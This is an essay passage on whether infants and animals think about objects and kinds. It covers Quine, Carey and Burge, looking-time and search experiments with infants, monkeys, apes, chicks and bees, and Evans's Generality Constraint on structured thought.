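Butterfill complains that the notion of being "sensitive" to a principle is uninformative. He points out that Renée Baillargeon, whose experiments Bermúdez cites, makes the much stronger claim that infants form hypotheses about physical events and revise them in light of new evidence. Sensitivity does seem too easy to satisfy. A fox's eyes might follow a rabbit past the edge of a hedge just because they were already moving that way, and that would fit the principle of continuity. We would have better reason to say that the fox expects the rabbit to continue if it also waited at the far end of the hedge, dug where the rabbit had gone underground, and gave up when it saw the rabbit leave. Bermúdez can require this range of behaviour without agreeing with Baillargeon that the infant or the fox tests hypotheses.

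### Carey on what comes before grammar

Carey takes up Quine's claim about children and sets aside his claim about translation. She assumes that adults think about middle-sized physical objects, and that words such as "dog" and "table" express sortals. A sortal is a concept that gives criteria for where one thing ends and another begins, and for when a thing is the same one as before. On her reading, Quine holds that babies and toddlers have no sortals. She hypothesizes instead that they have some from the beginning, and that these enable them to learn words like "a" and "another".

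Evidence that would decide between these is surprisingly hard to find. A toddler who says "bottle" only when there are bottles around may still be registering only that there is more bottle, without thinking of any bottle as an individual object. In one experiment, 17-month-old girls who heard "This is a dax" applied the word to other dolls of the same type, whereas those who heard "This is Dax" kept it for the original doll. They seem to have distinguished a kind from an individual, but Carey shows how Quine could explain the result without that distinction. A girl who hears her brother called both "Rupert" and "a boy" may have learned only that something has to look very much like him to count as "Rupert", and only somewhat like him to count as "a boy".

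Another experiment compared solid objects with substances. Two-year-olds who learned a name for a brass plumbing joint applied it to a plastic joint of the same shape, and not to small pieces of brass. When the name was for a hair gel in a distinctive shape, they went by substance rather than shape. Many two-year-olds use nouns without "a" or the plural, so they draw this distinction when they have only begun to learn the grammar that marks it. But a child without sortals could produce the same results by going by shape for some kinds of stuff and texture for others, as we go by shape for macaroni and texture for sand.

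Carey suggests stronger evidence. English-speaking children learn "a" and the plural before most of the other words that Quine thought they had to work out together. If they understand these correctly from the start, they can't have reached that understanding by adjusting the whole set together. With infants who don't speak, we can test how many things they expect to see when the features of the scene don't determine the number, as with two identical toys in different places. Carey concludes from such experiments that even young infants have one sortal, physical object. But she thinks that babies under about 11 months may lack more specific ones, such as cup or bottle, and may think of cups and bottles in something like the way Quine described. Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy (2013) considered it unclear from earlier studies whether even one-year-olds apply concepts of kinds or only track surface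 features.

If Carey is right, infants think about more than the features of a scene. Her evidence does not rule out thoughts about parts or stages of objects, since an infant who expects two toys could be expecting two series of toy stages. She rules these out by assuming that adults think about objects. That assumption is more reasonable than it may seem, because Quine's argument applies to adults as well. If something other than grammar determines that adults think about rabbits rather than rabbit stages, an infant who tracks and counts things as adults do may well have it too.

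### Burge on seeing bodies

Quine, Strawson, Evans and Davidson all hold, in different ways, that a creature can represent an object only if it can also represent some of the general conditions for doing so, such as criteria for telling one body from another. Tyler Burge attacks this assumption in his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*. He calls it "Individual Representationalism" (*Tyler Burge's Main Claims*, 2011).

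Burge thinks we first represent objects in perception. On his view, as Schwarz summarises it in *Review of Tyler Burge*, an organism can attribute properties to an object without language, and without knowing what it takes to be that object, as long as it stands in a suitable causal relation to its environment. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012) adds that this is why perception can be so widespread. On Burge's view, animals need only meet the conditions that make perception possible. Few could perceive anything if they also had to represent those conditions.

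On this view, the relevant evidence comes from the science of perception. For example, does the fox's visual system register a rabbit as the same size when the rabbit runs away and its image shrinks? Does it keep track of the whole rabbit when a fence post hides part of it? If so, the system responds to something in the field and not just to the pattern of light on the eye.

This does not yet single out rabbits, because light from a rabbit is also light from its parts and its present stage, so the fox is causally related to all three. Williams notes that this is why a theory of meaning can't escape Quine's problem just by requiring a causal connection. Burge needs to add that the best explanation of what the fox sees and does refers to rabbits. The fox chases, catches and eats whole animals, and saying that it sees stages doesn't make any of its behaviour easier to explain.

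In other sciences, we would usually take this as a reason to think that the more complicated hypothesis is false. Quine would agree about physics, where a theory can be wrong even if it fits all the evidence, but he thought there was nothing for a translation to be wrong about once it fits what speakers are disposed to say. Burge takes representation to be a basic kind that psychology uses to explain behaviour, so he thinks there is a fact about what the fox represents and that simplicity can be evidence of it. If he is right, the arguments from Evans and Bermúdez give us reason to reject parts and stages, but if Quine is right, they only show which description is more convenient.

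Quine could also accept much of what Burge says about perception. He called children "body-minded" and, as Carey explains, allowed that their perceptual systems pick out individuals so that they know what to grasp. He denied only that this gives them the concept of an object. On such a view, the fox might see a body but think only "rabbit here". The case of the bitten rabbit suggests how we could tell whether it thinks more than that. If two rabbits look the same and the fox chooses between them because of what it did to one of them earlier, it must distinguish them in memory and in deciding which to chase, not only in vision.

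### Ontologies unlike ours

A creature's ontology could differ from ours and still be determinate, as long as the difference affected what the creature expected. Carey's account of young infants may describe an actual case. In *Infants' Metaphysics*, Xu and Carey (1996) distinguish the general sortal of a bounded physical object, which identifies things by place and movement, from sortals such as dog or car, which rely on further properties. If a cup goes behind a screen and a toy duck comes out, you would conclude there are two things, because cups don't turn into ducks. An infant with only the general sortal would have no reason to conclude this and could take the duck to be the thing that went in, using standards of identity that are definite but different from ours.

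We can also imagine an animal that keeps track of whatever lives in a particular burrow. If a rabbit living there bites it and another rabbit then moves in, the animal is wary of the new rabbit and ignores the old one when they meet elsewhere. It seems to count all the successive occupants as one thing, which is easy to describe although English has no word for it. The animal is not afraid of the particular rabbit that bit it, and if it approaches the burrow calmly whenever nobody is living there, it is not afraid of the burrow either.

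It would still be uncertain whether this animal thinks of the long-lived occupant or of stages of it, just as it is uncertain whether we think of rabbits or of stages of rabbits. But we could still establish that its thought differs from ours. There may also be cases that nothing about the animal settles. If two rabbits moved into the burrow together and then left in different directions, the animal might not tend to follow either one as the rabbit it was wary of. Its ontology would be indeterminate in that case, as ours is when we ask whether a shed is still the same shed after someone has replaced most of its planks.

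## Experiments on how infants and animals individuate objects

Psychologists have used toys and screens to test infants and animals on problems like the one facing the imaginary fox, which had to choose between two identical rabbits. Young infants can't say what they expect and are poor at reaching for things, so most experiments with them measure how long they look.

### What longer looking shows

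In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants watch an event that can end in either of two ways. The endings look much alike, but adults would find one of them surprising. If infants look longer at the surprising ending, the researcher concludes that they expected the other. Often the researcher first habituates the infants by repeating a display until they lose interest.

This conclusion assumes that longer looking is a sign of surprise, though not surprise in Davidson's demanding sense. But infants also look longer at things that are new, complicated or moving, and sometimes at familiar things they are not yet bored with. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* (2024) says the cause of longer looking is still "hotly debated".

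Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation of expectation*, tested whether looking time can distinguish surprise from a response to novelty. They habituated 6-month-olds to an object, then compared how they responded to a new object and to a secret switch of one object for another. The infants looked longer in both cases but glanced at another person more after the secret switch, so only this "social looking" distinguished the two.

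In 2024, Kunin and colleagues pooled 76 studies of infants' physical and psychological reasoning. They found that unexpectedness and visual novelty each made infants look longer by a similar, fairly small amount, and that the two effects varied independently. This supports the looking-time method in general, but researchers still have to rule out novelty or familiarity as the cause of each result.

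### The rod and the rotating screen

In 1983 Philip Kellman and Elizabeth Spelke showed 4-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle. The rod's two visible ends moved from side to side together until the infants lost interest. The researchers then took the block away and showed either a whole rod or two short rods with a gap between them. The two short rods matched the parts the infants had seen, but the infants looked longer at them than at the whole rod. They seem to have taken the two ends to be parts of one connected thing. Infants who had seen a stationary rod behind the block showed no such preference.

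A preference for novelty doesn't easily explain this, because the middle of the whole rod was the only part the infants had never seen. The ability may not be present at birth. Alan Slater and colleagues later found that newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had been seeing two pieces. When the block is narrow, 2-month-olds respond as the 4-month-olds did.

In a 1987 experiment, Renée Baillargeon tested infants for object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. Infants of about four and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. Baillargeon then put a box in its path. In one event the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 112 degrees, where the box would block it. In the other it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants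 looked longer at the full swing, although they had already grown bored with that movement. Infants of three and a half months who had lost interest quickly in the first part also looked longer at the full swing.

Critics replied that a full swing gives infants more movement to watch, and that infants who are not completely bored may prefer what is familiar. Susan Rivera and colleagues reported in 1999 that infants of five and a half months preferred the full swing even with no box in the way. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* (2020) describes a test without the swinging movement, in which a screen opened to show either an object or an empty place and the researchers measured changes in infants' pupil size. They found evidence that 18-month-olds expected the hidden object to be there, but no such evidence for 10-month-olds.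 Younger infants may have the expectation without showing it in their pupils, but the rotating-screen result is no longer strong evidence on its own.

### One plus one

Roskies used a 1992 result of Karen Wynn's against Davidson. Wynn's study tested 64 five-month-olds in total, according to Education Week's *Q & A* (1992). Some infants saw a Mickey Mouse doll on a stage before a screen went up to hide it. After seeing a second doll added, they looked longer at one doll than at two. Other infants started with two dolls, saw a hand take one away from behind the screen, and then looked longer at two.

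In both cases the wrong number of dolls is also the number the infants saw just before the screen went up, so a preference for the familiar could produce the same result. Wynn avoided this problem in a further test, in which sixteen infants saw one doll added to another. They then looked for an average of 11.9 seconds at three dolls and 10.0 seconds at two. Neither display matched the single doll they had started with, and infants who expected only "more than one" would have had no reason to look longer at three.

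Attempts to repeat Wynn's findings have had mixed results. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced the original pattern when they analysed their data much as she had. A fuller analysis showed that boys and girls behaved differently, and that the boys did not behave as she would have predicted. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, combined 26 samples from 12 studies, with a total of 550 infants. Infants looked longer at the wrong number by 0.34 of a standard deviation, a small effect. Correcting for unpublished failures reduced it to 0.24 by one method and to about zero by another. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore concluded that the effect is probably real. It was reliable with puppet stages but not with computer screens, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the reliable effect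 with puppet stages is that the person moving the puppets always knows which ending is coming.

Even if the effect is real, infants may not be adding. According to Carey's *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* (2002), Wynn suggested that infants represent the number of dolls with analogue magnitudes, the inner states that pigeons seem to use for dots. The main alternative is that infants open an object file for each doll. An object file is a temporary record that the visual system keeps attached to a thing as it moves. It can include the thing's colour or shape but does not need to. An infant with two files open and one doll in view would have an unmatched file, even without any symbol for "two".

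Uller, Carey and colleagues (1999), in *What representations might underlie infant numerical knowledge*, compared two versions of the task. When infants saw the first object on the stage before the screen hid it, they looked longer at the wrong number of objects. When the screen was up from the start and both objects went behind it one at a time, the 32 infants showed no reliable preference. The sum is the same in both versions, so the difference is hard to explain if infants are adding numbers. It makes sense if they are updating a mental picture of particular objects, because that is easier when they have already seen the first object in place.

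Lisa Feigenson, Carey and Marc Hauser found further evidence for object files in 2002. Infants of 10 and 12 months watched crackers being placed one at a time into two containers, then crawled to one of them. They chose three crackers over two, but did no better than chance with four against two or six against three. If they were using analogue magnitudes, four against two should have been easier than three against two, because the ratio is larger. The results fit a limit of about three object files open at once.

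### Ducks, balls and screens

Xu and Carey's first experiment tested whether 10-month-olds can work out from movement alone that there are two objects. Two screens stood side by side with a gap between them. For one group of 12 infants, a toy duck came out from behind the screens at the far left and went back, then an identical duck came out at the far right and went back, and nothing crossed the gap. When the screens moved aside, these infants looked for 9.3 seconds at one duck and 7.5 seconds at two.

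For another 12 infants, a single duck went back and forth across the gap. They looked longer at two ducks, though the preference was just short of significance, and they may simply have found a second duck interesting after seeing one for so long. Both groups saw a duck on the left and on the right. The important difference was whether a continuous path joined the two appearances. Spelke and Kestenbaum had obtained a similar result with 4-month-olds when nothing crossed the gap.

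The other experiments used a single wide screen, so there was no gap between screens where infants could see whether one toy or two was moving. A duck came out on one side and went back, then a ball came out on the other side and went back. An adult concludes there are two toys. The table compares infants who saw this with infants who saw both toys at once before the same sequence, and with infants who saw only the endings.

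| Age | What infants saw before the screen moved | Looking at one toy | Looking at two toys | Looked longer at two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | No toys | 8.3 s | 11.7 s | 12 of 16 |
| 10 months | Two different toys, one at a time | 7.3 s | 10.3 s | 15 of 16 |
| 10 months | Both toys at once, then one at a time | 6.7 s | 6.8 s | 5 of 16 |
| 12 months | Two different toys, one at a time | 8.7 s | 7.7 s | 4 of 16 |

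Infants prefer two toys to one when they have no reason to expect either. Losing this preference is therefore the sign that they expected two. The 10-month-olds who saw both toys at once lost it, but those who saw a duck and then a ball kept it, as if they had seen neither. The 12-month-olds, who saw familiar things such as a bottle and a book, also lost the preference. Xu and Carey had expected the 10-month-olds to succeed, which makes it less likely that their hopes influenced the results.

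The younger infants noticed the difference between the toys, but did not conclude that there were two objects. In a third experiment, infants who saw the same duck repeatedly soon looked at it less, while those who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not. Xu and Carey prefer the interpretation that the infants left open whether there was one object or two. You might do the same if you saw a leaf on the pavement on your way to work and another in about the same place on your way home. Another possibility is that the infants took there to be one object that was sometimes yellow and duck-shaped and sometimes white and round. The infants would have a different ontology on each interpretation, and we cannot determine from the looking times which is correct.

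Two other methods showed the same change between 10 and 12 months. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, Van de Walle, Carey and Prevor (2000) let infants reach into a box and measured whether they searched for a second toy after taking one out. A simple preference for looking at certain displays cannot explain the change in searching, because reaching is a response to what may still be in the box. In *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, Xu et al. (1999) showed infants a toy duck standing on a toy car. The 12-month-olds, but not the 10-month-olds, used the difference in kind to divide the display into two objects.

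It is less clear why the younger infants fail. Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, suggested that the task is hard because infants have to compare two separate events, one with a screen and one without, rather than keep track of a single event as it unfolds. Lin et al. (2024) describe simpler experiments with a single event, in which infants look longer if a large ball goes behind a screen and a small one comes out, provided the screen is too narrow to hide both. So infants expect the ball to keep its size, but even at 12 months they often fail to infer from a difference in size that there are two objects.

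That combination is odd, because if a ball can't shrink, there must be another ball somewhere. Baillargeon and others explain it by saying that infants have one system that keeps object files and another that reasons about physical events, and that the two do not always share information. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, propose instead that infants learn which features follow which, without representing objects at all. Their account explains the failures with the duck and the ball well, but it has more trouble with the two identical ducks, where the result depended on whether anything crossed the gap.

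Success at 12 months also has more than one explanation, because a duck differs from a ball in shape, colour and texture as well as in kind. Cacchione and colleagues discuss evidence that 12-month-olds infer a second object from a difference in shape between two kinds of thing, but not from a similar difference between two cups. This suggests that kind matters to them. But things of different kinds usually differ in several other ways too, and infants might infer a second object only when the total difference is large enough.

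### Whether words help

The change at about 12 months comes when many infants begin to understand nouns. Xu and Carey asked parents which of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book" their babies understood. The thirteen 10-month-olds who understood at most one looked for 10.1 seconds at two objects and 6.3 seconds at one. The ten who understood two or three looked for 6.0 seconds in both cases, like infants who expect two objects. The parents were guessing, and the groups were small. Learning words could also be a cause or an effect of thinking about kinds.

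Xu (1998), in *The Role of Labeling in Acquiring Kind Concepts in Infancy*, tested this by naming the toys aloud to nine-month-olds. In a study of 24 infants, some heard "a duck" and "a ball" as each toy appeared, and others heard "a toy" both times. Compared with infants who saw only the endings, those who heard two labels behaved as if they expected two objects, and those who heard one label did not. The difference between the two labelling groups did not reach the usual standard of statistical significance. In a larger set of experiments, Xu (2002), in *The role of language in acquiring object kind concepts in infancy*, found that two different labels helped infants individuate the objects, but two tones, two other sounds or two emotional expressions did not. She calls words "essence placeholders", meaning that an infant learns from a word that there is a kind of thing here before learning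 what makes something a member of that kind.

Infants can use labels to individuate even objects they cannot see. In *Labeling Guides Object Individuation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, an experimenter looked into a box and said either two different made-up nouns or the same one twice. Infants who had heard two nouns searched the box longer after taking one object out. *Do Early Nouns Refer to Kinds or Distinct Shapes?* reports that 10-month-olds expect things with different names to make different sounds, and things with the same name to make the same sound, whether or not they look alike.

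These findings support part of what Quine said about children, because words affect how infants divide up what they see. But a 9-month-old does not yet know how "same", "another" and the plural work together, which Quine thought she needed. Two labels also seem to help only an infant who can already think of there being two things. The 4-month-olds who saw identical objects emerge from separate screens had no labels.

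### Monkeys, apes, dogs and chicks

If individuating things by kind required words, animals should behave like 10-month-olds. Earlier experiments had shown that rhesus monkeys search a box for longer when they find a different food from the one they saw go in. In 2007, Webb Phillips and Laurie Santos tried to separate kind from appearance by using pieces of apple and coconut that looked alike. The monkeys' only clue to what had gone into the box was the fruit the piece came from. They searched longer when the piece they found was from the other fruit. However, apple and coconut taste different, so the monkeys might have expected a certain taste rather than a certain kind of thing.

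Natacha Mendes, Hannes Rakoczy and Josep Call tested three species of great ape in 2008. In their first experiment, apes saw one or two objects go into a box and always found just one. They reached in again more often if they had seen two. In the second experiment, the apes saw one object go in and found either that object or one of a different kind. They reached in again more often when the object they found was different. Juliane Bräuer and Call reported in 2011 that dogs also individuate objects by their properties.

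If an ape that saw a grape go into the box and found a piece of carrot reaches again only because it still wants the grape, it must already take the grape to be something other than the carrot, and to be still in the box. A more serious alternative is that an unexpected object excites the animal and makes it reach more in general. Mendes and colleagues left open whether the apes were using sortals or tracking properties in some simpler way. In either case, these animals can do something that human infants begin to do at about the time they learn words, so language can't be the only way to acquire this ability.

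*Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents or objects by a bonobo* (2025) notes that apes reliably track one hidden object, even when someone moves it, but struggle with more than one. The study tested whether that limit is general, and reports that a bonobo called Kanzi could keep track of who was hidden where. This extends the earlier findings, but with only one animal. Kanzi had also learned to communicate with a large set of symbols, so he is a poor test of what apes can do without any training in language.

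*Origins of Knowledge* (2015) points out that human infants could have learned what they know about hidden objects in their first few months. By contrast, researchers can control everything a chick sees after hatching. Chicks also form an attachment to the first conspicuous object they meet and follow it, so an experimenter can tell where they think it is by watching where they go. Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara gave inexperienced chicks a choice between two screens, only one of which was the right height or slope to hide the object they were attached to. The chicks went to that screen.

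Chicks also tend to approach the larger of two groups of familiar objects. Rosa Rugani and colleagues used this tendency in 2009 to show that chicks a few days old can follow additions and subtractions of small numbers of objects behind two screens, much as Wynn claimed for infants. Laura Fontanari and colleagues used the same tendency to test chicks, and reported that they individuate objects by colour. *Lateralized mechanisms for encoding of object* re-examines one of their samples, 12 female chicks raised with three green squares and three yellow ones.

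In *Individually distinctive features facilitate numerical discrimination of sets of objects in domestic chicks* (2020), chicks watched three objects disappear one at a time behind one panel and four behind another. They chose between the panels at random when the objects were identical red squares, but went to the larger group when each square had black lines at a different angle. So the distinctive features helped them keep the objects separate in memory.

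Surprisingly, chicks a few days old can do with colour what 10-month-old babies fail to do with a duck and a ball. One explanation is that the chicks are looking for their companions, which evolution may have equipped them to keep track of in particular. Another is that the screen task makes 10-month-olds look less able than they are, as Wilcox and Baillargeon thought. Some evidence suggests that the method matters for chicks too. *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects* (2022) used looking time instead of approach. Chicks looked for an average of 15.4 seconds when an object had unexpectedly gone and 12.7 seconds when they should have expected it to be gone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

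### Object files and weak expectations

Someone who accepts all these results could still say that object files belong to vision, and that the infant or monkey has no thoughts about objects. Xu and Carey mention a similar pattern in adult vision. When a red square and a green circle flash in alternating positions, adults can see the square turn into the circle if this requires less movement than each shape jumping to a new place. Position counts for more than colour and shape, as it does for 10-month-olds, even though the adults know that squares don't turn into circles. So the infants' success with movement might depend entirely on the visual system.

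The adult effect depends on millisecond timing, while the infants had to keep track of a toy behind a screen for several seconds. Infants' records of hidden things also affect what they do as well as where they look. Infants who crawl to the container with more crackers are using what they remember to get something they want. That is much of what we meant by saying that Malcolm's dog believes the cat is up the oak. If an object file can guide action in this way, calling it visual does not rule out that it is a thought.

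The evidence is weaker when looking and searching give different results. As *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task* describes, 8-month-old infants look longer when someone takes an object from a place where it should not be. But if 9-month-olds have found a toy several times in one place and then see it go into another, they often search the first place again. Yuko Munakata and colleagues proposed in 1997 that an infant's representation of a hidden object varies in strength, and that a weak one can make the infant look longer but can't overcome the habit of reaching to the old place.

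On this view there may be no simple answer to whether a 9-month-old knows where the toy is. Her expectation could still have a definite content, since a faint expectation that the toy is on the left is as much about the left as a strong one. But if the expectation rarely affects anything she does except where she looks, we have much less reason to call it a belief. It would also be harder to work out its content in the way Bermúdez proposes, from the success of her actions.

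### Which ontologies remain possible

The results make it unlikely that infants and animals register only that some feature is present at a place, thinking "duck here" as we think "raining here". Infants distinguish two identical objects by the paths they take. Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Carey and Andrea Solimando showed in 2002 that infants treat stuff such as sand differently from objects. In a version of Wynn's task, 8-month-olds watched an experimenter pour sand behind a screen or lower a solid object that looked like a pile of sand. The infants kept track of the solid objects but not of the poured sand. If they had registered only that more had arrived, they should have done equally well with both.

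These experiments do not rule out thoughts about duck stages. They also do not establish whether any of these creatures thinks in terms of kinds. A monkey that searches for the missing coconut may have a concept of coconut, or only a record of something with a certain smell and taste.

More experiments could test whether a creature thinks in terms of kinds. If it does, it should treat some changes of appearance as unimportant. It should accept that a puppy and the dog it grows into are one animal, and that a toy turned inside out is the same toy, but not that a cat has turned into a rabbit. If Malcolm's dog saw the cat run behind a shed and a rabbit run out, it might well go on searching behind the shed. That would be good evidence that the dog took the cat to be separate from the rabbit and still there, but not that it thinks in terms of kinds, because it could have told the two animals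 apart by smell alone.

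## Whether thoughts without language have parts that recombine

A dog that keeps searching behind the shed for the cat is keeping track of one particular animal. But a state with no parts could produce this search if all it did was send the dog behind the shed. To show that the dog's thought is structured, we would also need evidence that the dog can reuse in other thoughts whatever stands for the cat in this one.

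### Two abilities in one thought

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that anyone who thinks that a thing is F exercises two separable abilities. One is the ability to think of that thing, which they could also use to think that it is G. The other is a grasp of what it is to be F, which they could also use to think about other things. He called this requirement the Generality Constraint. As Beck (2011) illustrates it in *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought*, whoever can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F.

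Suppose our dog can think that the cat is asleep and that the neighbour's terrier is behind the shed:

| | Asleep | Behind the shed |
|---|---|---|
| The cat | The cat is asleep | The cat is behind the shed |
| The terrier | The terrier is asleep | The terrier is behind the shed |

If the dog's thoughts meet the constraint, the dog must also be able to have the other two thoughts in the table, even if it never does. A dog with one alarm for a sleeping cat and another for a terrier behind the shed would be limited to those two.

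The difference grows with the number of individuals and properties. A dog that can think of ten individuals and eight properties needs 18 abilities to have all 80 thoughts, while a dog whose thoughts lack recombinable parts would need 80 separate alarms. If the first dog gets to know an eleventh individual, eight new thoughts become available at once. This suggests a way to test for structure without language. We can introduce a creature to a new individual and see whether it acts suitably when that individual is asleep, hidden or eating, without learning each case separately.

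Evans preferred to say that a thought is structured because having it involves using several abilities, whatever goes on in the brain, and he did not claim that these thoughts are sentences in the head. He also limited the constraint to combinations that make sense, so someone who can think that the cat is asleep and that Tuesday is nearly over need not be able to think that Tuesday is asleep. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp has argued against this limit on the grounds that we understand sentences like "Tuesday is asleep" well enough to see that they are absurd.

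### Weaker requirements, and systematicity

Peter Carruthers thinks that the constraint asks too much, and that perhaps only humans come close to meeting it. *Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse, 2011) quotes the weaker version that Carruthers prefers: if a creature can think that *a* is F, then for some other property G and some other individual *b* that it could think of, it must be possible for it to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. This version replaces "every" with "some", so one new thought of each kind is enough.

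Taken literally, this requirement is even weaker, because the other ideas need only be ones that the creature *could* have. A dog whose only thought was that the cat is asleep would qualify, provided that it could have learned about a terrier and a shed. The version worth testing, which Aguilera Dreyse discusses, requires that the creature can make at least some new combinations of the ideas it already has.

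In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn described a feature of thought they called systematicity. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals' minds were systematic too, and that the best explanation was an inner code with its own grammar.

Systematicity is a claim about which capacities for thought in fact occur together, whereas Evans's constraint is a condition on what counts as a thought of the relevant kind. An animal that could represent a fox chasing a hen but not a hen chasing a fox would be a counterexample to Fodor and Pylyshyn's generalisation. Evans could say that the animal had not been having thoughts of the relevant kind about foxes and hens.

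A creature could also be systematic and still fail Evans's test. Suppose evolution had given the dog a separate alarm for each of the four situations in the table. The dog could register all four, but it would use one ability to register that the cat was asleep and a separate one to register that the cat was behind the shed. So we need to know which combinations a creature can manage and also how it manages them.

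### Dummett's proto-thoughts

The British philosopher Michael Dummett accepted that animals think in a way, but denied that their thinking has this kind of structure. In *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993), he compares them to a driver or canoeist who has to judge quickly how fast other traffic is approaching and how to avoid it. The person is concentrating hard, but not thinking in words. Dummett suggests that the person imagines movements superimposed on the scene ahead. He calls such states proto-thoughts and says that they cannot be separated from what the creature is currently doing and perceiving. In his view, animals have only proto-thoughts, while an adult human can also think about rivers in general when not canoeing.

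In 1884, Gottlob Frege wrote that a dog certainly notices whether it is facing one opponent or several, but he doubted that it has even a dim awareness of what being bitten by one bigger dog has in common with chasing one cat. If he was right, "one" is not a part of the dog's thoughts, although the dog responds to number in each situation.

José Luis Bermúdez calls views like Dummett's minimalist. In *Thinking without Words*, he replies that they can't explain how animals plan or choose actions for their results. Work on rats by Anthony Dickinson and others gives him good evidence. In an experiment that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food. The researchers gave them the same food away from the lever, then made them ill. When the rats had the lever again, they pressed it less, even though pressing no longer produced food and so could not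 have taught them anything new.

The rats most likely combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing the lever brings this food, and that this food is bad. The food has to be the same in both, just as the cat that Malcolm's dog wants to catch has to be the cat it thinks is up the oak. A habit of pressing whenever a lever was present would not have changed, because the rats were never ill while pressing. Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more training kept pressing despite the illness, as we would expect if their pressing had become a habit.

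The rat's choice depends on food that is not there, though a minimalist could point out that the rat is standing in front of the lever. Apes can choose even when the apparatus is absent. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans picked out a tool that they would need later, carried it to another room and brought it back, sometimes after a night's sleep. So some animal thought is not tied to the present scene, but this does not settle how much of it recombines. The rats needed one item that occurred in two states, which meets the weak version of the constraint but not Evans's.

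### Honeybees

Even an insect's mental states might have parts. A honeybee that has found food dances inside the hive. The angle of the dance indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the number of waggles indicates its distance. Other bees don't always act on the dance, and are less likely to set out if the food is far away. In experiments in 2000 that Aguilera Dreyse describes, Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught bees after they had fed, carried them in a dark box to an unfamiliar place and released them. The bees continued on their old course at first, then searched until they found a familiar landmark. From there they flew straight to the hive, along a route they had never flown before.

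In *The Philosophy of Animal Minds*, a collection edited by Lurz (2009), Michael Tetzlaff and Georges Rey argue that the processes behind bees' navigation are systematic, that an inner language best explains this, and that bees literally have the states researchers attribute to them. The systematicity of human thought might come from the language we speak, so bees, which have no language, are a useful test.

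The bees' dance fits Evans's table. A bee that can signal food 200 metres to the north and food 600 metres to the east can also signal food 600 metres to the north. But a weather station can show any wind speed with any wind direction, and nobody thinks it has concepts of speed and direction. Menzel's experiments show that bees can do much more than a weather station, but the free combination of distance and direction can't be what distinguishes them.

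Carruthers also argues that bees have states that work together as beliefs and desires do, in simple reasoning about how to get what they want, and that concepts are the parts of such states. He thinks a bee's mind consists largely of modules, specialised systems that work in isolation from one another. One steers the bee inside the hive by gravity and smell, and another steers it outside by the sun. A concept in one module may be unable to combine with a concept in another, so bees probably fail Evans's constraint, but Carruthers says they meet the weak constraint.

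Aguilera Dreyse objects that on this picture a bee has no single concept of its hive. Each module represents the hive differently and uses its representation for different purposes, so nothing makes the two representations cohere. This seems to show at most that the bee has two concepts of the hive. Anna also has two unconnected ways of thinking of her landlord, and we do not conclude that she has no concept of him.

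His other objection is more serious. He supposes that one module recognises flowers by colour and another recognises the hive by colour. The bee could then think that the flower is yellow and that the hive is yellow, but it would use a different ability in each case. It would not have a single concept of yellow that it applies to both, as Evans required. He adds that a module with a few built-in combinations would meet the weak constraint even if its parts could never take on a new role.

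The example is fictional, as Aguilera Dreyse says, and it shows what follows if bees' minds are divided in this way. A 2001 experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues suggests that they are less divided. Bees saw a colour at the entrance to a maze and found sugar if they then chose the arm with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees chose the matching pattern. Bees that had learned to match smells also went on to match colours. The bees may have had only a general signal that they had just met something, and not a concept of sameness. Either way, they used it with both smells and colours, which a bee with completely sealed modules could not do.

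Carruthers also considers the proposal that only slow, reflective reasoning is genuine thinking, which would make what we share with animals mere proto-thought. He replies that, for cognitive science, the distinctively human kind is only "faux-thought". That may be a fair response to someone who wants to reserve the word "thought" for people, but it does not show whether the bee's states recombine freely.

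### Thinking about what is not there

Camp argued in 2009 that free recombination is not enough for conceptual thought. A creature might be able to represent any individual as having any property, but only when the situation was in front of it. It would have little use for new combinations, because it would represent only those it encountered. Camp therefore added that a thinker must be able to use its representations when the things that normally cause them are absent, and she gave most weight to cases where the thinker calls them up for itself. Working out how to get something requires this, because the thinker has to represent a situation that does not exist yet.

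The weather station seemed unimpressive because it never shows a wind that isn't blowing. A bee that follows a dance represents food it cannot see, although the dance prompts it to do so. Bees also return to a feeder at the right time of day without a dance, so some of their states outlast the stimulus. But it is unclear whether a bee can bring such a state to mind to compare plans, as Camp's stricter condition requires. Mulcahy and Call's apes come closer to meeting it, since nothing in the second room showed them the apparatus that the tool would fit.

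In 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye reported a more extreme case. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty transparent cups, then pretended to empty one of them. When she asked the bonobo Kanzi where the juice was, he pointed to the other cup about two-thirds of the time. When he could choose between real and pretend juice, he usually chose the real juice, so he was not simply mistaken about the cups. He seems to have combined "juice" with "in that cup" while he could see that the cup was empty. But apes without Kanzi's training in symbols might not be able to do this.

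### Rank and kinship among baboons

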